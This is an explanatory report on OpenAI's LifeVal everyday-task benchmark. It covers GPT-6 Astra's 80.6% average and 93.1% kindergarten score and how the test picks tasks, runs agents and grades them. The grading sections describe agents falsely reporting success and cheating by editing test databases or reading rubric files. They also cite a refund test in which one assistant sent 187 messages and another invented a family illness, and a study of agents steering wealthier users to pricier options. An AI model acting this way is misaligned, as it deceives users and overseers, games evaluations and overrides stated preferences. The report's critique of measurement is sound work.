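# GPT-6 Astra's scores on LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday tasks

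## What LifeVal is and what OpenAI reported

LifeVal is a test of how well AI models carry out everyday tasks outside paid work, such as finding childcare, planning meals or filling in government forms. OpenAI published it on 2 November 2026 with scores for five of its own models. The newest of the five, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 80.6% over the whole test, which some press reports round to 80%. On one task, choosing a kindergarten after a move, it scored 93.1%.

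The 80.6% is an equally weighted average over 169 tasks, while the 93.1% is the score on just one of them, the kindergarten task. That task contributes only about 0.55 of the 80.6 points, so the average would still have been about 80% if GPT-6 Astra had scored zero on it. The average is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model handles the kindergarten task, and a high score on that task is very little evidence about the other 168.

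The 80.6% is an average grade, not the share of tasks that the model completed. In *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum that extracts the data behind OpenAI's charts, 박정환 (2026) warns against confusing the two. Another AI model grades each attempt, meaning one run of a model on one task, from 0 to 1. OpenAI averages the grades over the attempts at each task, then over all the tasks, and reports the result as a percentage called "average reward". A model that did about four fifths of every task could therefore get roughly the same score as one that completed four tasks in five and failed the rest completely, though a user would notice the difference.

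### Benchmarks and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model is given and that are marked by the same rule, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the models. Many familiar benchmarks for language models resemble exams. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, where GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. Marking these problems is fairly simple because each has a known answer.

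Everyday tasks have no such answer key. In *OpenAI, Yapay Zekasını Günlük Görevlerde Geliştiriyor*, a Turkish news report on the launch, Kalaycı (2026) points out that the steps in shopping or picking the right kindergarten are vague and wide-ranging. Two families with the same budget in the same town may rightly choose different kindergartens, so whoever marks the result has to judge it against what that family asked for.

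The models in LifeVal also work as agents, which means they act on their own over many steps, for instance by browsing websites, filling in forms and producing files. In one sample task, described in 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), an excitable but detailed Chinese press account, a user wants to fly from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March with at most one stop, using the credit card points in their account. A chatbot could answer with general advice on airlines and points schemes, but an agent has to search for flights on that date, rule out those with more than one stop, find out how many points the user has, and work out which of the remaining flights the points will cover. A mistake at any of these steps, such as searching for flights on 10 March, can make the whole result useless.

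杨 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* that the kindergarten task also requires more than a list of kindergartens, because the model has to narrow the choice by location, budget, commute and the family's needs. Some of that information is on public websites, and the model may have to find some of it in the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI says it has trained its models to act in three ways. In browser use, the model reads web pages, clicks and types. Computer use extends this to other programs on a screen, such as a spreadsheet. Connectors let the model read or act in another service, such as email or a calendar, without going through the screen.

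### GPT-6 Astra and its settings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two months before it published LifeVal. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow over the next days. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises it as "the world's best computer use model" and says it can take over chores such as filling in online forms and organising a calendar. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes the supposed advance as sparing developers from building a dedicated link to every application that an AI system needs. OpenAI designed Astra to move through browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs much as a person does.

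OpenAI promoted the model for everyday errands from the start. Its demonstrations showed the model searching for a pediatrician, hunting for an apartment and dealing with an appointment at the DMV, the American vehicle licensing office. Another was titled "Kindergarten analysis". These were edited clips of individual runs, so they are evidence that the model can complete such tasks, but weak evidence of how often it does. A benchmark with repeated attempts is a better way to measure how often it succeeds.

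The four earlier models in the comparison are GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which followed between March and July 2026. Across the whole series, the LifeVal average rose from 49.3% to 80.6% in less than nine months.

Each score also depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. The model thinks by generating text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), so more thinking takes longer and costs more. OpenAI charges developers $50 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra generates. LifeVal reports results at low, medium, high and xhigh effort and, for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only, also at max.

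The 80.6% is GPT-6 Astra's score at xhigh effort. At max effort it scored 82.5%, as 박정환 found in the chart data, at an estimated cost of $20.04 per attempt. The difference matters when comparing LifeVal with the other benchmark scores in OpenAI's publicity, because OpenAI gives the scores on the launch page as the maximum at any effort. By that convention, the headline LifeVal score would have been 82.5%. OpenAI instead used the xhigh scores for all five models, which at least keeps the nominal setting the same across them.

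The effort labels are nominal because they do not fix an amount of thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by an independent testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra needed about a third as many tokens on a set of coding tests as GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, did at max effort. The ratio may well be different on LifeVal's everyday tasks. Still, the labels are best read as a ranking of the settings within one model, because two models that both run at xhigh may do quite different amounts of thinking.

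### Why OpenAI built the test

OpenAI describes *LifeVal* on its page as a benchmark "measuring how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks". In the announcement, the company says it aims to go beyond academic tests of knowledge and measure how far AI can help with people's decisions and daily responsibilities. In a post quoted by 新智元, OpenAI says that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to benefit all of humanity, it should help people complete the everyday tasks that matter most to them.

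OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it already had a test of paid work, called GDPval. LifeVal helps to fill the gap left by this focus on paid work by covering unpaid work at home, such as looking after a parent with diabetes or applying for food assistance.

The paper that accompanies LifeVal also makes a social argument. Many low-income households give up benefits they are entitled to because the paperwork is too demanding, a problem researchers call administrative burden. An assistant that filled in the forms correctly and for free could help these households get that money. The argument depends heavily on accuracy, since an error in a benefits application can do the applicant more harm than an error in a shopping list.

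OpenAI has commercial reasons too. Kalaycı places the release in the company's competition with Meta, Anthropic and Google over personal assistants. Meta's assistant, Muse, reached 10 million downloads in the United States in its first 40 days, and OpenAI introduced a rival called Dots in the same period. LifeVal therefore measures something OpenAI is trying to sell, and OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and supplied the AI model that marked it. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want more outside checking than for a test with an independent owner.

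OpenAI had been using LifeVal for about a year before the announcement. It says it used the test during that time to track its models and decide what to improve. A company that relies on a test for its own decisions has a good reason to make the test informative, since a flattering but useless score would mislead its own engineers. But it will also tend to fix the failures that the test exposes, and the score can then rise faster than the model's ability on errands that the test leaves out. Training in browser and computer use is broad enough that a good part of the improvement probably carries over to other tasks, but LifeVal cannot measure how much because it doesn't test those tasks.

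### What OpenAI published and what it held back

The release consists of a web page and a 16-page paper. The web page's text contains few numbers, and most of the data is in interactive charts and fold-out tables.

| Item | Published? | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average scores of five OpenAI models | Yes | A chart on the web page, ordered by release date |
| Scores at each level of reasoning effort | Yes | A second chart, with tokens, waiting time and cost per attempt; the times and costs are estimates |
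| Sample tasks | Yes | A selection, some with GPT-6 Astra's score |
| How OpenAI chose the tasks | Yes | The web page and the paper |
| How the models ran and how OpenAI graded them | Yes, in outline | The paper |
| Full set of tasks | No | 杨 and 박정환 both note its absence |
| Grading code | No | 杨 |
| Error ranges for the scores | No | 杨 |
| A leaderboard that outsiders can reproduce | No | 杨 |

Early reports disagree about whether OpenAI published the grading method and the environment in which the models ran. 박정환 wrote that the announcement omitted both, and found no separate release that supplied them. On the same day, 新智元 linked to the paper, which is on OpenAI's file server and covers both. So 박정환's criticism applies to the web page but not to the release as a whole.

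The numbers also differ. The web page lists 169 tasks and a survey of 3,995 people, while 新智元's summary of the paper gives 148 tasks and a little over 3,800 people, and doesn't explain the difference. The smaller numbers could come from an earlier version of the test, or be what was left after some filtering. The right number of tasks for the 80.6% score is 169, because the caption of the chart showing that score gives that number.

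Kalaycı calls LifeVal an internal tool, which is accurate about the test itself. LifeVal has a public web page, and OpenAI has published the results there, but not most of what is needed to produce them. Nobody outside the company can run the full test on a model from Anthropic or Google, or repeat OpenAI's runs to check the scores.

The sample tasks can also make GPT-6 Astra's results look better than they are. Press reports cited three of its scores: 98.0% for organising volunteers before a flood, 93.1% for the kindergarten and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above the model's average of 80.6%, so it must have scored lower on other tasks.

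The missing error ranges matter when comparing models with similar scores. A model will not get the same grade every time it attempts the same errand, so another round of attempts would produce a slightly different average. An error range would show how large that variation is likely to be. Without one, readers can't reliably tell whether a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models reflects a real difference or luck.

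## How the tasks were chosen, run and graded

### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI drew its first list of tasks from two large records of how people spend their time. For the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, interviewers ask a representative sample of Americans what they did during a single 24-hour period, where they were and who was with them (Rinderknecht and Pastoor, *Studying Americans’ Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data*, 2026). The latest results include the average time per day that people spent on work, household activities and leisure in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). The Multinational Time Use Study pools similar records from other countries. 新智元 reports that OpenAI looked at how people in 25 countries spend their days.

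These records make it harder for OpenAI to fill the test with errands its models happen to do well. But a diary of one day is likely to miss tasks that are rare but important, such as choosing a kindergarten or preparing for a flood. Time spent is also a weak measure of a task's value, since a family might need only two hours a year to apply for food assistance worth thousands of dollars.

An assistant also couldn't take over much of what people do all day. Economists separate unpaid work from leisure with a rule called the third-party criterion, which Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell describe in *AI, household time, and productivity* (2026). An activity is work if you could in principle get someone else to do it for you. By that rule, cooking and filling in forms are work, and watching television is not. LifeVal doesn't cover only work in this sense, because one of the sample tasks concerns watching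 a match with a grandmother. An assistant can presumably make the arrangements, but it can't watch the match on someone's behalf.

OpenAI then surveyed 3,995 people. It asked them several questions about each task to learn how much they wanted a personal assistant's help with it, according to 박정환. The tasks OpenAI chose cover caregiving, health, education, household paperwork, personal finance, shopping and government services.

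Choosing tasks by demand is sensible, because what people want help with doesn't depend much on what OpenAI's models can do. The weak point is the step from the survey to the final list. 박정환 notes that the announcement doesn't include the survey answers for each task, so readers can't check whether OpenAI left out tasks that people wanted but that were hard to run or mark. Some omissions seem almost unavoidable, because an AI grader can mark a shortlist of nannies against a parent's criteria but would struggle to mark a phone call that comforts a sick relative.

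OpenAI's web page gives the number of tasks as 169, while the press summary of the paper gives it as 148. The difference is unexplained, but it probably has little effect on the headline score. If the 169 tasks include all 148, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 70% on the 21 extra tasks, its average on the other 148 would be 82.1%. If it averaged 90% on the extra tasks, its average on the other 148 would be 79.3%.

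Despite the data from 25 countries, LifeVal is mostly a test of American life. The survey sample matched the make-up of the US census, according to 新智元, and the example tasks reflect this. 박정환 lists an application for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, in Texas, a search for a home in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and a review of answers to the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. He concludes that OpenAI has given no reason to expect the same score in Korean or with Korean government services. The score probably carries over fairly well for a task like planning meals for someone with diabetes, but it is a much worse guide to benefit applications abroad, where the rules, the website and the language all differ.

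### The $1.7 trillion estimate

OpenAI also asked people in its survey what they would pay for a perfect assistant that did these tasks for them. 新智元 reports that US consumers would spend $1.7 trillion a year. That is about 5% of US GDP, or about $6,300 a year ($525 a month) for each of roughly 270 million American adults.

The value Americans get from existing AI tools is a useful comparison. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of US adults whether they would give up chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one month in return for a sum of money. In March 2026, users wanted $124.50 on average to do so. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

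The total is an estimate of consumer surplus, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines as the most a person would pay for something minus what it costs them. OpenAI's $1.7 trillion is about ten times as large.

People actually pay even less, since most chatbot users pay little or nothing. If all 115 million American users subscribed at $20 a month, they would still spend about $28 billion a year, less than 2% of OpenAI's estimate.

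| Quantity | Amount per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's estimate | $1.7 trillion | What US consumers say they would pay for a perfect assistant |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate | $172 billion | What today's chatbots are worth to their US users, beyond the price |
| Every US user on a $20 subscription | $28 billion | A generous ceiling on what users would spend at that price |

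The three amounts measure different things, so none of this refutes the $1.7 trillion. A perfect assistant would be worth far more than today's chatbots and would attract people who have no use for a chatbot now. OpenAI's amount also includes the price people would pay, which consumer surplus excludes.

Still, the estimate may be too high as a forecast of spending. It rests on what people say they would pay for a product that doesn't exist, and people tend to name generous amounts when they don't have to hand over the money. And if OpenAI asked about each task separately and then summed the amounts, it probably counted the same money several times. Someone who would pay $50 a month for help with childcare and $50 for help with taxes may well not have $100 to spend on both.

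A few respondents can also greatly affect such a total. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user wanted $11.40 to go without chatbots for a month, less than a tenth of the mean. Most of the $172 billion therefore comes from a minority who value the tools very highly. If OpenAI's data are similarly skewed, the typical American would pay much less than $525 a month.

The $1.7 trillion estimate is better evidence that the tasks matter to people than of what GPT-6 Astra is worth. Taking 80.6% of it, or $1.37 trillion, does not give the value the model delivers, because LifeVal weights all tasks equally, whatever people would pay for them. A benefits application that is four-fifths complete may also be worth nothing, because the office will reject it.

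### Running an attempt

An attempt starts with a request and the task context, which is information about the user. The requests are short, and some are demanding. In one that 新智元 takes from the paper, a person who had brain cancer 26 years ago is changing doctors and wants a PDF summarising all their health information and past visits, plus a list of questions for the next appointment. In another, a parent wants three candidates for a full-time nanny, chosen from a set of CVs. The nanny must know first aid and CPR, must not smoke, and should cost $25 to $30 an hour.

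Some of the information the model needs is in the context rather than the request. 新智元 gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner plan and mentioned a peanut allergy in a chat six months earlier. A model that doesn't check that chat will plan a menu without accounting for the allergy. Scores fall sharply when the context is removed.

The model then works on the task through a browser, other programs and connectors. It may have to log in to a website, filter search results, click buttons, fill in a form and write a document. 杨 notes that the user must be able to act on the result.

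新智元 calls this setup a reinforcement learning environment. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a score, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training environments and benchmarks both have to start each run from the same state and score it automatically, so the term isn't evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal tasks themselves.

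Two facts about the environment would help a lot in judging the scores, and public accounts settle neither of them.

It is unclear how much of the task context is real. 新智元 writes that the test connects to users' real ChatGPT histories and saved memories, but doesn't explain whose they are or whether OpenAI edited them. Real histories would make the test harder and more convincing, because people contradict themselves, change their plans and mention important details in chats about something else. Histories written for a test tend to be tidier, with important details where a careful reader will find them. For tasks involving medical records or bank accounts, OpenAI would need the person's consent and would have to remove identifying details. A mixture of real conversations and invented documents therefore seems most likely, but this is a guess.

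It is also unclear whether the websites are live or simulated. On the live web, prices, opening hours and availability change from day to day, so models tested in different months face different tasks. Tasks can also expire. The request for a flight from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March works only while airlines are selling seats for that date. A simulated site avoids these problems, but it may also lack the pop-ups, broken pages and robot checks that trip up agents on real sites, in which case the score would overstate how well the model does in an ordinary browser.

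Many tasks must be at least partly simulated or stop before the final purchase or submission. OpenAI's charts cover five models at four levels of reasoning effort, plus two models at max, for a total of 22 combinations. Running all 169 tasks once with each combination would take 3,718 attempts, and OpenAI ran each task several times. It is very unlikely to have bought thousands of plane tickets or sent Texas many invented applications for food assistance. 新智元 writes that a grader checks whether the model really bought a ticket, but the model presumably did so in a test account or on a copy of a booking site.

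Other testers have combined live and simulated parts. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) tested six AI assistants on recovering £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. The assistants could read the live web, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message and had simulated recipients answer it. Over 15 simulated days, one assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages that would otherwise have gone to real recipients, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. A similar arrangement would suit LifeVal's tasks because it keeps the information realistic and spares real nannies and officials from getting test messages.

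### Grading the result

When the model has finished, graders mark its attempt against the task's requirements. For the nanny task, these presumably include three candidates, CPR and first aid, no smoking and the right hourly rate. 新智元 reports that OpenAI developed two graders that run on GPT-5.6. The completion grader checks whether the model actually did what the task required. The anti-cheating grader looks for technical shortcuts used to get credit, and any attempt in which it finds one scores zero.

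A completion grader is necessary because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. For example, a model may write that it has submitted a form when the website rejected it for a missing date of birth. A grader that read only the final message would give full marks, but one that also checks the state of the website or the finished file can detect the failure.

An agent with access to a computer has plenty of opportunities to cheat on a test of household errands. It might find a file that contains the grading requirements, or change the data behind a simulated website so that a booking appears in the list. NIST, the US government's standards institute, judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule, because an unintended solution can mean the test no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it measures. If a model gets a booking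 by editing a test database, for example, the result doesn't show whether it can book a flight for a real user.

Intent can be hard to judge, however. If an agent skips an airline's search page and reads the flight data from the site's code, a user would probably be happy with the result, but a strict grader might give it a zero. Because of the zero rule, LifeVal measures both ability and good conduct. If the anti-cheating grader rejected 2% of attempts that would otherwise have scored 0.8 on average, the overall score would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

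An assistant can also behave badly without taking a technical shortcut. In the refund test by Vals AI, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 told five organisations about an illness in the user's family and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request. An assistant that did this on a LifeVal task could still produce the result the user asked for. Whether it lost marks would depend on whether the requirements covered honesty and privacy, and on how closely the completion grader read the messages along the way.

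#### A model marking its own family

These graders may mark too generously, because OpenAI's model is marking OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 also marks its own attempts, since it is one of the five models in the comparison. Models from one company learn from similar data and training, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had both learned the wrong income limit for a benefit, for example, Astra would fill in the form wrongly and the grader would miss the error. A grader may also give higher marks to work that is written and laid out like its own.

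Marking is usually easier than doing the task, which should limit the bias. To check a shortlist of three nannies, the grader only has to compare three CVs with the parent's criteria, while the model had to find those three among all the applicants. Detailed requirements also help, because they leave less room for taste. "Is every flight on 9 March?" has a clear answer, unlike "Is this a good travel plan?" The bias is therefore probably smallest where OpenAI has broken the task into facts that a grader can look up, and largest for plans and recommendations.

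Judging by press accounts, OpenAI's main safeguard is a separate grader for cheating, together with at least three rounds of cross-checking by human experts. 新智元 doesn't make clear whether the experts reviewed the tasks and their requirements before any model ran, or the grades afterwards. They more likely reviewed the tasks, because three rounds of human checks on many thousands of attempts would be a huge amount of work. That would also fit OpenAI's practice elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for biology research whose tasks experts wrote and reviewed.

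Experts who review the tasks can remove requirements that are unfair or impossible to meet, but they won't notice if the AI grader is too lenient. To check for that, people have to grade a sample of the same attempts without seeing the AI's grades, and then compare the two sets. Neither 新智元 nor 박정환 reports how often LifeVal's graders agree with people.

Outsiders could see roughly how much to trust the automated grades on *GDPval*, OpenAI's earlier test of paid work, but they can't do that for LifeVal. *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Human experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and gave written reasons for their preferences. OpenAI then charted how well an automated grader agreed with the experts, released 220 of the tasks and opened the grader to the public.

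A small calculation gives an idea of how much grading errors could matter. Let *p* be the true share of requirements that a model meets, *a* the share of unmet requirements that the grader wrongly passes, and *b* the share of met requirements that it wrongly fails. If each requirement counts equally, the measured score is

measured score = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

If a lenient grader passed 20% of the failures and failed 2% of the successes, a measured score of 80.6% would correspond to a true score of 77.7%. If a stricter grader passed 10% of the failures and failed 5% of the successes, the true score would be 83.1%. These error rates are invented but not extreme, and they move the result by about three percentage points down or up. The model would still look good at everyday tasks in either case, but a gap of less than one point between two models could be due to grading errors.

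The graders' release date also complicates comparisons over time. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, but OpenAI had been using LifeVal since about the autumn of 2025. Unless OpenAI had an early version of GPT-5.6 by then, it must have graded the older models with something else at first. It presumably regraded them with the new graders before publishing all five scores in one chart, since the comparison would make little sense otherwise.

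### From grades to a single score

The average reward has a simple formula, where *N* is the number of tasks, *nᵢ* the number of attempts at task *i*, and *rᵢⱼ* the grade of attempt *j* at that task:

average reward = 100% × (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [ (1/*nᵢ*) × Σⱼ *rᵢⱼ* ]

Suppose a tiny version of LifeVal has three tasks, and a model attempts each of them three times.

- Booking a flight gets grades of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.8.
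- Finding a nanny gets 0.9 every time, which averages 0.9.
- Filling in a benefits form gets 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.7.

The average of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.8, so the model scores 80%. If OpenAI ran the nanny task another ten times, that task's average would become more reliable, but the task would still count for a third of the score.

Models with the same 80% score can be very different to use. The table shows three imaginary models that each attempt five tasks five times.

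| Imaginary model | Grades | Average reward | Attempts finished in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always leaves something out | 0.8 on every attempt | 80% | 0 of 25 |
| Can't do one of the tasks | 1 on every attempt at four tasks, 0 on every attempt at the fifth | 80% | 20 of 25 |
| Fails at random | 1 on four attempts at each task, 0 on the remaining one | 80% | 20 of 25 |

With the model that always leaves something out, you have to finish every errand yourself, though you may still save a lot of time. The model that can't do one of the tasks is easier to work with once you know which task not to give it. The model that fails at random is the most awkward, because you have to check every errand. The average alone doesn't show which of these GPT-6 Astra most resembles.

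The gap between the average grade and the share of finished tasks depends on partial credit, meaning grades between 0 and 1. 박정환 found no exact definition of the reward on OpenAI's page and treated partial credit as a possibility. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the three sample tasks, 98.0%, 93.1% and 90.4%, make it close to certain. If each attempt could score only 0 or 1, and each task had the same number of attempts, each task would need at least 303 attempts to produce all three percentages. For 169 tasks, that would be more than 51,000 attempts for one model at one setting. OpenAI much more likely made a few attempts at each task and gave partial credit.

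Because LifeVal gives partial credit, the share of attempts in which GPT-6 Astra met every requirement could be anywhere from zero to about 80%. Some other benchmarks report this stricter measure. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* (2026) describes a test of how well models handle messy material from everyday life, such as scattered notes and messages. The test's headline figure is the percentage of tasks a model solved. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 grading criteria, or about 13 per task.

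Meeting all of 13 requirements is much harder than meeting most of them. If a model met each one with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 in only about 5% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would do so in about half. To complete 80.6% of tasks without a fault, it would have to meet each requirement about 98.4% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong date can spoil several requirements at once, so the share of flawless attempts would be higher than this calculation suggests for the same average grade. LifeVal's tasks may also have fewer than 13 requirements each. Even so, someone who gives GPT-6 Astra a task should expect a flawless result less than four times in five.

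## The kindergarten task and its 93.1%

### What the task asks for

According to 杨, the model has to choose a suitable kindergarten for the child of a family that has moved, and sign the child up, taking into account location, budget, commute and the family's needs. 新智元 mentions only the choice. The difference matters to a parent because enrolment goes beyond advice and involves a deadline and paperwork. Neither account mentions enrolment dates, but a task that includes signing up would almost have to involve them.

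The text of OpenAI's paper lists the parts that make up every LifeVal task, but it doesn't go through the kindergarten task. The right-hand column below is invented to show what each part could look like for that task.

| Part | What every LifeVal task has | Invented kindergarten example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A clear statement of what the user wants | "We've moved. Find the right kindergarten for our daughter and apply." |
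| Task context | Past ChatGPT conversations, saved memories, files and any other details the model needs | The new address, the parents' working hours, a budget of $400 a month, a peanut allergy |
| Starting state | Data already in the accounts when the attempt begins | An email from the school district with enrolment dates |
| Environment | Simulated services where the model can act, plus a browser that searches an offline copy of the web | An inbox, a calendar and an enrolment website |
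| Rubric | The grading requirements, with points for each | Points for the right catchment area, the costs, the commute, the allergy and the application |

The task's writer was probably a parent who knew how the choice had turned out. OpenAI only accepted writers who had done the task several times in their own lives and had followed the results for over a year. It looked for tasks in 148 categories of activity, which explains the "148 tasks" in 新智元's account. The writers also shared their real ChatGPT histories, with identifying details removed or replaced by invented ones.

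This makes the rubric more realistic than one written by someone who had only read about kindergartens, because a parent who has done the school run for a year knows whether the commute was bearable. But the rubric still describes what was right for one family.

### How an attempt could go

OpenAI and 杨 describe the broad actions in this walk-through: reading the context, searching the web, comparing options, acting on websites and delivering a result. The family and its mishaps are an illustration. Suppose the family has moved across an American city. Kindergarten there is usually the first year of school and is free at public schools, so the budget matters mainly for private kindergartens and after-school care.

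The model starts with the information it has about the family. It can access all of the user's past conversations except those the user archived or deleted, but it may not find the relevant facts in them. OpenAI examined grading requirements from across LifeVal that depended on a single source of personal information. The model it tested met 55.8% of them when the information was in the additional details supplied with the task, and only 33.3% when it was in past conversations. When OpenAI moved the additional details into old conversations, the 55.8% success rate fell to 41.5%.

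One likely reason is that the model often searched the conversations by keyword. In the invented family's case, a search for "kindergarten" would turn up last month's chat about schools but miss an old request for birthday cakes without peanuts. Saved memories may also still contain the old address after a move. Given how poorly the model did with old chats, its 93.1% suggests that most of the important facts in the real kindergarten task were somewhere easier to find.

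Next, the model has to work out which kindergartens the child can attend. Many American school districts assign children to public schools by address, so the nearest school may be outside the child's catchment area. If the model gets the catchment area wrong, it can write a detailed and well-argued comparison of schools that won't take the child.

The model then compares the remaining options. A drive that takes 12 minutes at noon may take 30 at eight in the morning. A free kindergarten that closes at half past two may cost more than a private one once the family pays for care until five. The model also needs current fees, but a school's page may show last year's.

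LifeVal may not reliably catch an outdated fee. The grader works only from the evidence it receives, which includes the conversation history, the rubric, the model's answer and files, and a record of what changed in the simulated services. If the rubric only requires a monthly cost for each kindergarten, an answer with an old price could get full marks. If the rubric contains the exact price, a model could lose marks for finding a newer one, because the stored copy of the web can change between runs.

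If the task includes enrolment, the model's last step is to fill in the application and attach documents such as proof of address and vaccination records. It might prepare everything correctly and then stop to ask the parent for approval, which many parents would want. The grader gives credit only for completed actions, so the model could lose points for stopping there.

A good result would name one kindergarten and a fallback, give reasons based on the invented family's circumstances, and state the costs, the deadline and whether the application has been submitted. The model has plenty of time for this, since OpenAI allows eight hours per attempt.

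### What 93.1% measures

The 93.1% is GPT-6 Astra's average grade over its attempts at this one task. It doesn't mean that 93.1% of families would get the right kindergarten. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to give the model requests from many families with different locations, budgets and needs, and count how many got a result they could use. Repeating one family's request many times shows how consistently the model handles that request, but tells us very little about how it would do for other families.

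It also doesn't mean that 93.1% of the attempts succeeded. Here are two invented sets of ten grades with the same average.

| Invented set | Grades | Average | Perfect attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small gap every time | 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93 | 93.1% | 0 of 10 |
| One bad failure | 1 on nine attempts, 0.31 on the other | 93.1% | 9 of 10 |

In the first set, the parent always gets a nearly complete result and has to find what's missing. In the second, the parent usually gets a perfect result, but one time in ten the model makes a mistake like choosing a school outside the catchment area. A family normally makes this request once, so the second pattern is more dangerous if nobody checks the result and probably more convenient if somebody does.

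Even a small gap can be serious, depending on which points the model lost. On a hypothetical 29-point rubric, a score of 93.1% would mean the model earned 27 points and lost two. The child might lose their place at the school if those two points were for the enrolment deadline, whereas the parent could quickly look up a missing phone number.

Nobody can work out the number of attempts from the 93.1% score, since a single attempt that earned 27 of 29 points would produce it. 박정환 reports that OpenAI averaged several attempts per task, but neither he nor OpenAI's paper gives the number.

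The number of attempts matters because an average over only a few can easily be lucky or unlucky. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of the bad failure in the second set on each attempt and otherwise scores 100%. Another ten attempts would average 100% about 35% of the time, and 86.2% or less about 26% of the time. OpenAI's paper includes 95% confidence intervals, although 杨 reported that there were no error ranges. The intervals are for averages over the whole test, so they don't show how much the kindergarten score might vary.

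Mistakes by the AI grader also matter more for one task than for the whole test. OpenAI had 17 people grade GPT-5.5's work on 30 tasks, one attempt at each, and compared their grades with GPT-5.6's. The people's grades averaged 83.6% and GPT-5.6's averaged 84.2%. But the correlation across the 30 attempts was 0.864, so the grades could still differ considerably on individual attempts. If the human grades had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percentage points, for example, predicting them from the AI's grades would typically leave an error of about 10 points. Averaging over 169 tasks largely cancels out such errors, but they may remain in the score for a single task.

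LifeVal's tasks are also more likely than many real requests to include the information the model needs. Before accepting a task, OpenAI's reviewers checked that the model could complete it with the information provided. OpenAI also had one model attempt the task and a second look for faults in the rubric, the context or the environment. These checks make sense in a benchmark, because an impossible task measures nothing useful. But nobody checks a real request this way, and a parent may forget to mention that the grandmother doing the pick-up has no car.

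Neither 杨 nor OpenAI's paper gives the reasoning effort used for the 93.1%, though it was probably xhigh, the setting used for GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% average. They don't give the other four models' scores on the task either, so it's unclear whether GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at choosing a kindergarten or whether the task was already easy for OpenAI's models.

My overall reading would be too strong if it treated the score as meaningless, though.

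The 93.1% average is decent evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do most of the work of choosing a kindergarten for a family whose circumstances are well documented. A model that often chose schools outside the catchment area or ignored the budget would be unlikely to score that high on a rubric written by someone who had faced the same choice.

### The September demonstration

OpenAI had already promoted GPT-6 Astra with a kindergarten demonstration in September, titled "Kindergarten analysis". On the launch page, OpenAI claimed that the model can do many time-consuming "life tasks" faster than the user can. According to a footnote, the times shown with the clips are how long the demonstration runs took.

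OpenAI doesn't say on the launch page or in the LifeVal paper whether this was the LifeVal task. It could have been, since OpenAI had been using LifeVal internally for most of a year by then. But "analysis" suggests a comparison of kindergartens, while 杨's description of the LifeVal task includes signing the child up. Even if the tasks are the same, a single edited clip adds very little evidence to an average over several attempts.

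### What a parent should still check

Contacting the school or the district is the most useful check. They can confirm whether the new address is in the catchment area, whether a place is still available and when the application is due. A high LifeVal score is weak evidence on all three, because the model searched an offline copy of the web and a vacancy can disappear in a day.

Parents should also check each fee against the school's own page, which takes only a minute. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a test of ten models on consumer tasks such as shopping, found that they were prone to making up key information such as prices, even with web search turned on. Those models are about a year old, and GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

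It is also worth asking for the cheapest acceptable option and checking whether the model left any out. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some did so even when the user explicitly asked for the cheapest. The experiments didn't cover kindergartens, but an agent that has read a family's emails could similarly guess what the family can afford.

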